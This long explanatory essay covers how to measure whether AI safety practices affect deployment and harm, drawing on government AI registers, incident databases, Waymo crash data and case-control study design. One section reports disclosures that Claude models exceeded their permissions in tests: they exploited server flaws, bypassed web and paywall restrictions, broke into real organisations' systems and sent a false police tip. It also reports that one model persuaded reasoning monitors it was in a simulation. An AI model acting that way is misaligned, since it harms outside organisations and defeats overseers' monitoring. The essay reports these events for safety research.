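Several governments keep lists of AI systems, mainly so that the public can see what is in use. They differ in when a project has to appear and in what happens to it afterwards:

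| Register | Entry compulsory from | Stopped projects | Withdrawn systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU database of high-risk systems | Just before sale or use | Missing from the public part | Stay, with a status label |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | The pilot | Missing if they stop before the pilot | Stay, with the label "Retired" |
| US federal inventories | Development or purchase | Included if they last until a yearly count | Can disappear after one year |

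The AI Act's EU database covers uses such as screening job applicants. Under the original Act of 2024, a provider has to register a high-risk system before putting it on the market or into service. A company that tests such a system in real-world conditions also has to register the test and record whether it ended the test early. These entries would capture some stopped projects, but the public normally can't see them.

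It is too early to judge how complete the database will be. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments now in force moved the obligations for these systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the European Commission had wanted to drop registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. That would have let a provider leave the register by reclassifying its own system. The May 2026 deal reinstated mandatory registration, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026).

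The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires UK central government bodies to publish a record for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly. The requirement applies from the pilot onwards, though teams can publish earlier. Under the government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), teams are advised to start filling in the record during design but are not expected to publish it if the tool never reaches a pilot. Departments may therefore hold records of abandoned tools, and a researcher could request them under freedom-of-information law.

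The number of published records grew from 59 in May 2025 (Government Digital Service, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) to 125 by the time of a later article on the scheme, *Designing transparency for government AI*. By the end of 2025, departments had met a target to publish records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. But the target excluded the public bodies attached to departments and relied on departments to identify their own tools. When asked in Parliament how many AI tools were in use, the minister Ian Murray replied that no single reporting system counts them all (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The share of tools that the records cover is therefore unknown.

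Murray also described something close to registering projects when they are funded. Before a team receives money for a relevant tool, it must commit to publishing a record. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), only some spending requests have to address this commitment, and a team that answers "no" must explain why but isn't automatically rejected. A bigger problem is that the team has only promised a record at this stage, and if the project stops before its pilot, it doesn't have to publish one. The government could easily fix this by publishing the list of promises.

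The US inventories are the closest of the three to a real register. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires most federal agencies to list AI uses that are still in development, as well as those in pilots, in operation or retired. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the retired share at roughly 9%, which would be about 325 uses.

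Those 325 would be a valuable sample, but they combine stopped projects with withdrawn systems. An agency marks an AI use as retired if it was in the previous year's inventory and the agency has since stopped developing or using it. A researcher can tell the two apart by looking up the previous year's entry, if the entries can be matched. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that some agencies' entries lack the identifying numbers needed to match them, and that the combined lists for 2023 and 2024 omitted these numbers. The inventories also miss any project that an agency starts and cancels between two yearly counts.

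The inventory also can't show whether the stopped projects had used a safety practice. OMB asks about testing, independent review and monitoring only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Even for those uses, Brookings found that more than 85% of entries lacked some of the required information about risk. OMB doesn't ask why a use ended, and the only project date it collects is when the pilot or full operation began.

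Coverage also varies a lot between agencies. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 in a year, and told FedScoop that its reporting had changed, not its use of AI. Growth in the inventory is therefore weak evidence of growth in AI projects. The size of the increase is also uncertain. FedScoop puts it at nearly 70% and Global Government Forum at 105%, apparently because they start from different totals for 2024.

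The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. It labels algorithms as in development, in use or out of use, so a stopped project could stay visible. But registration was voluntary at first, so an agency could drop a project in its third month without ever listing it.

### What a project register should record

A register that could test the claim about safety practices would need much less detail than the UK's records, but it would need it earlier. A team would enter its project when it gets a dedicated budget. For a large AI model, where the version is often the natural unit, the developer would enter each version on the day training starts. The chest-scan tool that failed on images from older scanners might have this entry:

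| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Permanent number | 2027-0412 |
| Parent project | None |
| Date of funding | March 1, 2027 |
| Safety practice planned | Outside audit before the pilot |
| Planned release | In routine use at three hospitals by March 1, 2029 |
| Date the practice took place | Not reached |
| Status in September 2027 | In development |
| Outcome | Stopped on November 1, 2027 |
| Reason | Performance |

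The team fills in the first five fields at the start and can't change them later. The planned practice and the date it took place need separate fields. In this example, the team planned an audit, but the project stopped before the audit took place. A researcher who looked only at completed audits would put the project in the group without the practice and repeat the mistake of the Ontario inhaler study. With both fields, the researcher can compare projects by their planned practices, or follow each project over time as its status changes.

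The planned release is equivalent to the main outcome in a clinical trial. If the firm had ended up with one doctor trying the tool on Fridays, it might have called that a deployment in its annual report, but the result would not have met the entry's specification of routine use at three hospitals. Plans can change for good reasons, so the team should be able to add a new, dated plan, as long as the original stays visible.

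Teams would update each project's status twice a year. If an update doesn't arrive, the register should mark the project as overdue, because a project that stopped a year ago would otherwise still look active. Someone then has to contact the team, since counting overdue projects as stopped would penalise whichever group is less reliable at filing updates.

A short list of codes for why a project ended would probably be enough: performance, data, cost, a safety finding, a legal problem, a change of plans, or a merger with another project. Teams should be able to choose more than one. The code for a safety finding is especially useful because it separates projects that a safety practice stopped from projects that failed despite it. Teams may pick the least embarrassing code, so the registrar should check a random sample of entries against test reports and meeting minutes.

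Some entries would have to be sealed temporarily. The public would see a sealed entry's number and date immediately, and its contents two years after the project ends or five years after entry, whichever comes first. If OpenAI had entered GPT-6.1 Astra in such a register, outsiders would eventually have learned what happened to it even without the Wall Street Journal's story.

Somebody also has to make registration compulsory. Public buyers could do this by copying the journals' rule. A health service could announce that from 2029 it will only buy AI systems whose developers registered them at the start. Developers don't know which projects will sell, so they would have to register every project they hope to sell to the health service. The rule wouldn't cover tools that companies build for their own use. Requiring registration for those would take a law, or a condition in the company's insurance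 or funding.

### Secrecy, evasion and cost

Companies will object that a register will reveal to competitors what they are working on. Sealing entries addresses most of this objection, and drug companies already accept more exposure, since a trial's public entry identifies the treatment and the main outcome while the trial is still running. As another compromise, the UK policy lets departments shorten a sensitive field, or mark it as exempt with a reason, while the rest of the record stays public. OMB also lets US agencies withhold some entries, but not to prevent embarrassment.

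The registrar has to hold the sealed contents, because a company that held them could keep its failures sealed forever. This would be true even if the company published a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code computed from the text that no longer matches if anyone edits it. The fingerprint would only stop the company from rewriting the entry. The register should also publish how many entries are still sealed, including any that must stay secret for security reasons, so that researchers know how much they are missing.

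Late entries are harder to prevent, as the trials that registered after measuring their outcomes show. A team could wait six months and register only if the project looks promising. If a budget or contract is available, comparing it with the entry's automatic date stamp would reveal the delay, and buyers could then refuse the system. If buyers make exceptions, as the journals did, the register will slowly fill with projects that survived. Researchers should analyse late entries separately, because a high success rate among them would suggest that teams are waiting for promising results before registering.

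A vague entry such as "improve services with AI" lets a team count almost anything as a success. The form can prevent much of this by requiring a group of users, a date and a level of use, and the registrar can send back entries that leave these out. Trial reports became more specific after registration began. Of the trial papers Kaplan and Irvin studied, 7 of the 30 earlier ones didn't specify a main outcome, but all 25 later ones did.

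Teams could also split or rename projects. For example, a firm could register one project, divide it into five tools, drop four, ship one, and report one success out of one. If each tool has its own number and lists the original project as its parent, the four dropped tools stay visible. The same links would show when a firm folds a failed project into a successful one. OMB already prohibits agencies from reusing the number of a retired entry, but this rule helps little when agencies leave the numbers out.

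Eligibility shouldn't depend on a label that a team can change later. In April 2026, US agencies had to make certain high-impact AI uses comply with minimum safety practices or end those uses. FedScoop reports that several agencies revised their inventories around that time and that some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. Some of these changes may have been justified, but a study of high-impact systems would lose those uses from its sample. A budget threshold applied on the day of funding is harder to adjust afterwards, although the registrar would need to add up any small budgets that fund the same project.

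Paperwork would be a greater burden for small developers. Most teams need about three to five hours to write a UK transparency record once they have the information, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. At five hours each, 1,000 projects would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working for a year. The short form above should take less time, though updates and the registrar's checks would add some. A start-up with three employees could be exempt below a certain budget. The results then wouldn't apply to very small projects, but the exemption wouldn't bias the comparison among larger ones, because it depends on the budget, which is known before the project begins.

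## What incident reports can and cannot show

A register follows projects from the start, whereas an incident report usually comes much later, after an AI system has gone wrong in use. Incident reports are the easiest public evidence of AI failures to find, and they are mostly relevant to the claim that safety practices reduce harm. They are little help in judging whether a practice gets more projects deployed, because a project that stopped before anyone used it has normally harmed nobody and has no report.

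### How three databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that held more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Each record gives the date, what happened, who built and deployed the system and who was harmed, with news stories or court filings attached.

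The standard fields in an incident report don't cover how many people used the system, how often they used it, or which safety practices the developer had followed. Editors also normally leave out errors that occur only in testing. They count it as near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. This is reasonable for a database of harm, but it means the database misses some of the best safety work and records safeguards mainly when they fail.

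The AIAAIC repository, where Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandoned systems, relies on public contributions too, but it accepts controversies as well as incidents.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies on software instead of volunteers. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later coverage is likely to become a separate event, so a scandal that returns to the news a month later could be counted twice. The OECD gives two different figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor finds each day, around 10 and 30, and accepts that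 these are probably a subset of all cases.

All three sources depend on somebody noticing an event and making it public. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting to be overrepresented, and harm inside private organisations to be underrepresented. They warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a measure of exposure, such as how much people used each system.

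### Better detection looks like worse safety

Even when the amount of use is known, incident reports can mislead if companies differ in how hard they look for incidents. Suppose firm A's systems cause 10 incidents per million uses and the firm detects 80% of them. Firm B's systems cause 30, and it detects 20%. If both publish everything they find, A reports 8 incidents per million uses and B reports 6. A customer who trusts the reports will choose B, whose systems cause three times as many incidents per use.

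The reported incident rate is the true rate multiplied by the detection rate, which is the share of incidents detected. A's true rate is a third of B's, but its detection rate is four times as high, so its reported rate is 4/3 of B's. The ratio of detection rates distorts this comparison just as the selection factor distorts an odds ratio.

The same thing happens within one company over time. If B installs monitoring that raises its detection rate to 80% and also halves its true incident rate to 15, its reported incidents double from 6 to 12. A manager who gets a bonus for fewer reported incidents would therefore have an incentive to cancel the monitoring.

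### Anthropic's search through its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, discloses four kinds of behaviour by the company's Claude models, found through this kind of internal monitoring. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

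In one case, Claude sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about it on October 7. According to press reports that month, the tip dated from July and the police had marked it as spam. The police had the tip before Anthropic contacted them, but nothing in it led them to recognize an AI incident.

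In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed anything. Without the search, outsiders would probably have counted zero incidents.

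That search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. It was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic had meanwhile begun to monitor more closely, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human.

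The growing number of disclosures therefore isn't good evidence that Claude became less safe during 2026. The search also doesn't show that Claude is safer than its competitors, since a company can be good at finding incidents and still have many. In the worst of the three July cases, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

These reports include a denominator, but the incident rate depends heavily on which denominator is used. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000. Four in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower. Most of the added transcripts didn't come from cybersecurity tests, so they gave the model less opportunity to attack anyone. The first rate is more relevant to the risk of such tests, though test runs vary in length, and those with incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

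Databases can also preserve an early version of events. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes three affected organisations and dates the incidents to between April and July, which leaves out the January case. The monitor's software writes each summary when it creates the entry, so a researcher who needs the final count has to check the company's later reports.

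Developers can estimate a detection rate by staging incidents and counting how many their monitors catch. Anthropic did something similar by running its newer monitors on the real transcripts. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but monitors that read the models' written reasoning missed the most worrying incident because the model had persuaded them that it was in a simulation. A single detection rate for all incidents would hide that miss. Staged incidents may also be easier to catch than real ones, which would make the estimate too high.

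### Miles as a denominator

Driverless cars are much easier to study because companies know how far their cars have driven, and a crash is harder to overlook than a false form on a website. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest record. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

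Waymo calculates crashes per million miles and compares them with a benchmark for human drivers in the areas where it operates. It counts only miles without a human driver and includes crashes regardless of fault. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used this method several years ago for Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, taking the crashes from reports required by a federal order. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human benchmark of 2.80. That rate was based on only about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicted 20, so the later figures are much more convincing.

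The number of serious-injury crashes is still small. Over about 220 million miles through March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. This implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers. A count of 3 could vary quite a lot by chance, but even if 9 were more typical, the reduction would be 82%.

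Deaths are even rarer. The United States has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would have had only about three in 270 million miles, which is too few to compare death rates precisely.

The human benchmark is the weaker half of the comparison. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The results may not hold on a rural road in snow. US road safety officials also estimate that about a third of injury crashes never reach the police. Without a correction for these, human drivers look safer than they are, but too large a correction would make Waymo look better by comparison than it should. The benchmark also averages over drunk drivers and old cars, and a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat.

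Waymo's own researchers did much of this work, which is a reason for caution, but Quartz notes that it was peer reviewed and that Swiss Re, a reinsurer, collaborated on part of it. The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries per mile on the roads they use is strong, and far better than the evidence available for chatbots or hiring software.

### Why Waymo's record doesn't explain its survival

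Waymo's crash data, however good, can't show that its safety practices are why it is still in business. Waymo tests heavily, maps its cities in advance, fits its cars with expensive sensors, expands gradually and has a very rich parent company. Because all of these are found together in one surviving firm, any of them could have been decisive, and some may have made no difference.

We would also need data on companies that gave up, because someone who studied only Waymo might never ask whether other firms had followed the same practices and failed anyway. Cruise, owned by General Motors, published figures in 2023 showing fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. That October, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles, and in December 2024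 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. A favourable crash rate, at least over a million miles, was not enough to keep Cruise going.

California has required permits for testing autonomous cars since 2014. A researcher could start from the list of permit holders, find out which safety practices each had adopted by a fixed date, and then see which firms reached paid service. The sample would include firms that failed, though it would contain only a few dozen firms, and having a wealthy parent company would probably remain a confounder.

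### What the law makes companies report

New laws will add reports that don't depend on journalists, though most of these reports will stay out of public view:

| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Publication | Unreleased systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 | Covered |
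| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | Yearly reports by a state office | Covered in principle |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No general duty to publish | Only tests in real-world conditions |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | "Without undue delay" | No general duty to publish | Unclear before release |

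California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a developer can't avoid the duty to report incidents by keeping a model in-house. But the law sets a high threshold for a critical safety incident. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape oversight can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's definition largely follows California's.

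Under these definitions, Anthropic probably didn't have to report any of its four break-ins, since it described no injuries and found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done. The best-documented incidents of 2026 are public largely because a company chose to look for and publish them.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights. But its duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

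Anonymous summaries are hard to use for research on safety practices. If California announces that it received nine reports in a year, nobody outside the government can match them to companies, their practices or how much their systems were used. The federal order on automated driving is a better model because its published crash data include the company's name.

### Near misses

Serious incidents are rare, so a company that waits for them learns slowly. According to the AI Incident Database's history of its collection, US law requires the aviation industry to report incidents. Aviation also has a confidential system for less serious events. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional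 violation reported within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident.

NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation collects accounts of events that would otherwise leave no trace, such as a pilot mishearing an altitude and correcting it in time. With a similar system for AI, an engineer might report noticing, an hour before launch, that a test had run on the wrong version of a model. But the aviation reports are voluntary, and NASA warns users not to infer from them how common a problem is. A confidential system for AI would have the same limitation, so it would be useful for finding out how things go wrong but not for ranking companies.

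People also tend to draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a space mission manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, though they didn't necessarily think failure was less likely.

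In a similar incident at Anthropic, a research model broke into a company's systems but stopped on its own once it concluded that the target was real. In July, Anthropic listed this among its reasons for cautious optimism. It later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, and in September it reported that the stop may have been lucky, because the model carried on attacking in most of the re-runs. Unlike pilots, AI developers can often repeat a near miss to see how likely it was to end in harm. This seems like one of the most useful things to do with an incident report.

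### Good uses of incident reports

Incident reports are well suited to finding out why organisations withdraw systems. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to record responses such as suspending a system or disabling a feature, so a researcher can pick out the withdrawals and read the attached sources. But an organisation's first explanation may change. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. After a longer investigation, it also blamed reckless behaviour and biased reasoning by the models. A study that coded the cause in August would have missed those later findings about the models.

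Researchers can also use the reports to find withdrawn systems for a case-control study, as long as they find the comparison systems elsewhere and can establish when the systems in both groups adopted their safety practices.

Incident reports can also measure harm after deployment, if the amount of use is known. If one hospital tool has 12 recorded incidents in 400,000 scans and another has 5 in 50,000, the first has more incidents but a lower rate, 30 per million scans against 100. Such a comparison is safest when it uses outcomes recorded by someone other than the developer, such as a missed tumour that a later scan reveals, because it then depends less on the developer's own monitoring.

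An incident rate has to include systems that were later withdrawn. Suppose a company has ten systems with a million uses each. Nine of them cause 5 incidents each and the tenth causes 55, for a total of 100 incidents in 10 million uses, or 10 per million. If the company withdraws the tenth system and drops it from the annual report, the published rate falls to 5 per million. The withdrawal may well make future users safer, but that year's users faced an average rate of twice the published figure.

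## Comparing deployed with stopped projects in a case-control study

Finding out whether a stopped project had a safety review can take days, because the team has broken up, the files are on an old drive, and former staff may not want to talk. A case-control study limits this work because the researcher traces only a random sample of stopped projects to compare with the deployed ones.

Suppose a health ministry has funded 1,000 hospital AI projects, and 400 of them had an outside safety review in their first three months. Of those 400, 160 reached deployment (40%), and so did 180 of the other 600 (30%). The risk ratio is 1.33 and the odds ratio is 1.56. The ministry knows how each project ended, but it has no record of which ones had the review. Say it takes one hour to find out for a deployed project and 20 hours for a stopped one:

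| Stopped projects traced | Total hours | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 170 | 3,740 | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.27 |
| 340 | 7,140 | 1.56 | 1.14 to 2.11 |
| All 660 | 13,540 | 1.56 | 1.19 to 2.03 |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that are plausible given random variation. Tracing all 660 stopped projects takes nearly twice as long as tracing 340 but makes the estimate only slightly more precise. Sampling shortens only the tracing. The researcher still needs a list of stopped projects to sample from, so this design can't replace a register or a search.

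### Why the odds ratio survives

A random sample of 340 of the 660 stopped projects will contain, on average, 123.6 with the review and 216.4 without it. The odds that a stopped project had the review are therefore 0.57, the same as among all 660. The odds for deployed projects are 160 to 180, or 0.89. The odds ratio is 0.89 divided by 0.57, or 1.56.

This compares the odds of having had the review, whereas the question is about the odds of deployment. But the two odds ratios are always equal, because both reduce to the same expression, which here is (160 × 420) / (240 × 180). For this to work in a sample, a project's chance of selection mustn't depend on whether it used the practice (Kerr, Greenland and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*).

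The risk ratio, however, depends on how many stopped projects the researcher traces. In the sample, 56% of the reviewed projects and 45% of the others are deployed, a ratio of 1.24. A researcher who knows that the sample contains 340 of 660 stopped projects can scale up the number of stopped projects and recover the original deployment rates of 40% and 30%. Without a full list of projects, the researcher can't tell from the size of the sample how many stopped.

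### Doll and Hill's lung cancer study

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) is the classic model. Interviewers questioned 709 people with lung cancer, whom twenty London hospitals had reported. For each one, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital at about the same time. Among the men, 647 of the 649 with lung cancer had smoked, compared with 622 of the 649 others. The odds ratio is about 14, but it depends heavily on the two non-smokers among the men with lung cancer. The amounts smoked are firmer evidence. Of the male smokers with lung cancer, 26% had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the other male smokers.

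Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. They asked about smoking habits before the present illness, since illness can make people stop. They also wanted to keep interviewers from knowing which kind of cancer a patient had, but succeeded for only 61 of 1,732 patients.

They could still test whether this knowledge had influenced the interviewers. Doctors had wrongly suspected lung cancer in 209 patients, and the interviewers had believed them. If the interviewers had been exaggerating the smoking of lung cancer patients, these 209 would probably have been recorded as heavy smokers. Instead, their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

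### Building the two groups

The first step is to define the source population, which is all the projects that could have ended up in the study. Kerr and colleagues quote a textbook rule that researchers should define it at the start, as if they planned to follow everyone in it. For the ministry, it could be every hospital AI project funded between 2022 and 2024 and still running three months later. Researchers can then check whether each stopped project would have been among the study's deployed projects if it had succeeded. If the deployed projects come from a vendor's worldwide customer list and the stopped ones from British freedom-of-information requests, many of the stopped projects will fail this test.

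In a medical case-control study, the "cases" are people with the disease and the "controls" are the comparison group. Here the cases are the deployed projects and the controls are a random sample of the stopped projects. If the outcome is "in real use within two years of funding", projects still in development after two years also belong in the pool of potential controls, because leaving them out would remove slow projects from one side of the comparison.

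The researcher then has to establish when each project carried out the practice. In the example, a review counts only if it finished within the project's first three months, and every project in the study lasted at least that long. This avoids immortal time bias, because no project could miss its review by stopping too early.

The comparison needs more care when projects adopt a practice at different times. Medical researchers often compare each case with people who were still at risk on the day the case occurred. For AI, this would mean comparing a project deployed in month 14 with projects still in development in month 14, and checking which had adopted the practice by then. This solves the timing problem but leaves out the practice's effect on projects that have already stopped. If a review ends half of all reviewed projects in month four and changes nothing else, the survivors will reach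 deployment at the same rate as unreviewed projects. The odds ratio will be 1, even though the review has halved the share of reviewed projects that ship. Kerr and colleagues add that this odds ratio equals the ratio of the two deployment rates only under further conditions, for example, when the analysis matches on time and the practice's effect stays constant.

Finally, whoever decides whether a review took place shouldn't know how the project ended. One person can collect the documents and black out anything about the outcome, and another can apply a written rule, such as "a signed report from someone outside the hospital, dated within three months of funding". An assessor may still recognise a well-known product, so the researcher can borrow Doll and Hill's test and ask assessors to guess each project's outcome. If assessors recorded unusually many reviews for stopped projects that they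 thought had been deployed, they were probably reading the documents generously.

### What to adjust for

Deployed and stopped projects may differ in confounders such as size, sector, risk level and start date. Risk level could hide a real benefit of reviews, because risky systems are both more likely to get a review and harder to deploy. Start date could make reviews look useful even if they did nothing, because AI models were much better in 2024 than in 2022. If reviews also became more common over that period, later projects would be more likely both to have had a review and to be deployed.

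One remedy is to match each deployed project with a stopped one of similar size, sector, risk and date, as Doll and Hill matched patients by sex and age. Another is to sample without matching and adjust for these differences in the analysis. Matching too closely wastes effort, because a pair is informative only if one project used the practice and the other didn't. If a hospital reviews all its projects, for example, pairs from within that hospital add no information.

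It's a mistake to adjust for something that the practice itself changes. Suppose the review helps only by making the hospital's board more likely to approve a project. The board approves 200 of the 400 reviewed projects and 225 of the other 600, and 80% of approved projects in each group reach deployment. As before, 160 reviewed projects and 180 others are deployed. But among approved projects the odds ratio is 1, so a researcher who adjusts for approval will conclude that the review was useless. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* calls a variable like approval a mediator, and adjusting for it removes the review's effect from the estimate.

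Adjusting for a consequence of the practice can also make the practice appear to have an effect when it has none. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) traces this error and a bad choice of controls to essentially the same causal structure.

The researcher should use values from before the review. A review might lead the hospital to reclassify a system as low-risk, so the risk level should come from the original proposal. The final budget is also a poor measure of size because it includes the cost of any fixes the reviewers required.

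### Sampling from every project that started

The researcher can also draw the comparison group from all 1,000 projects instead of only the stopped ones. This case-cohort design gives the risk ratio. A random sample of 340 projects will contain, on average, 136 with the review and 204 without, the same proportion as the 400 and 600 among all 1,000. The odds of review are 0.89 among the deployed projects and 0.67 in this sample, and dividing the first by the second gives a risk ratio of 1.33.

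For AI projects this may often be the better choice. A manager is more likely to understand "a third more likely to be deployed" than an odds ratio of 1.56. The researcher also doesn't need to know beforehand how every project on the funding list ended, as long as all the deployed ones can be identified, which is usually easy.

About 116 of the 340 projects in the sample will have been deployed, so they will be in both groups. This overlap is legitimate, though Kerr and colleagues note that the statistical analysis then needs special formulas. Only about 224 stopped projects are left to trace, which cuts the total work from 7,140 hours to roughly 4,800 but somewhat reduces precision.

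Researchers can use the same sample to study several outcomes, as *Risk Ratio and Risk Difference Estimation in Case-cohort Studies* points out. Once they know which of the 340 projects had a review, a second study could compare the same 340 with systems that stayed in use for three years.

### Controls from an incident database

Using an incident database as a source of controls would save the work of collecting them, but most of the systems in it will have been deployed, as in the AIAAIC repository, so they belong with the cases. A safety review might also have kept stopped projects out of the news, and therefore out of the database.

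Suppose the database includes 10% of the stopped projects that had the review and 40% of those that didn't. The controls are then 24 projects with the review and 168 without. The odds ratio is 6.2, four times the true value, as the selection-factor rule predicts.

Epidemiologists call this Berkson's bias, after a problem with studies of hospital patients. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* gives an example from 1979, in which David Sackett looked for a link between respiratory disease and diseases that affect movement. He found almost no link in the general population, where the odds ratio was 1.06, but the ratio was 4.06 among people who had recently been in hospital, because having both diseases made a hospital stay more likely.

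The choice of controls can reverse a result. In *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*, Ueland, Basnet and colleagues (2026) studied whether diabetes is linked to torn shoulder tendons. With controls from a hospital's general records, type 1 diabetes appeared to raise the odds of a tear (odds ratio 1.78). When the study included only people who had had a shoulder scan, it appeared to lower them (0.75). About 3% of patients with tears had type 1 diabetes in both analyses, but the share among controls rose from 1% to 4%. Diabetes may cause other kinds of shoulder trouble, and people get shoulder scans because their shoulders hurt, which would explain the rise.

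Ueland and colleagues compared both control groups with the national rate of type 1 diabetes, which is about 1%. An AI researcher could similarly check how common the practice is in a small random sample of all funded projects. In the example, 40% of all projects and 36% of the stopped ones had the review, but only 12.5% of the controls from the incident database did. A gap that large is a good reason to be suspicious of the controls.

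Another problem with using withdrawn systems as controls is that it changes the question. von Euler-Chelpin and Lynge (2007), in *Selection of controls*, criticised a Danish study that compared women with high-risk breast cancer to women with low-risk breast cancer. More educated women had slightly lower odds of being in the high-risk group, which seemed to contradict an earlier study in which they got breast cancer more often. But every woman in the new study had breast cancer, so it couldn't show who gets the disease. Similarly, comparing systems in use with withdrawn ones may show which systems last, but not which projects reach deployment.

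### Memories, blank forms and new names

If there are no documents, the researcher has to ask people, whose memories may depend on how the project ended. This is called recall bias. A team that deployed its system has described its safety review many times, while a team whose project was stopped may have forgotten that it had one. If a quarter of the reviewed teams in the stopped group forget, the number of stopped projects recorded as reviewed falls from 240 to 180, and the odds ratio rises from 1.56 to 2.37. The bias could also run the other way, since a team that blames the review for ending its project is unlikely to forget it.

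Doll and Hill worried that people with lung symptoms would exaggerate their smoking. They checked patients with other respiratory diseases, who had a similar reason to exaggerate, and found that these patients' answers were much like everyone else's. A survey of AI teams could run a similar check by asking about something every project had to do, such as filing the ministry's data-protection form. If 95% of the deployed teams remember the form but only 75% of the stopped teams do, their answers about the review aren't comparable either. Checking a random sample of answers against invoices or calendars would also help.

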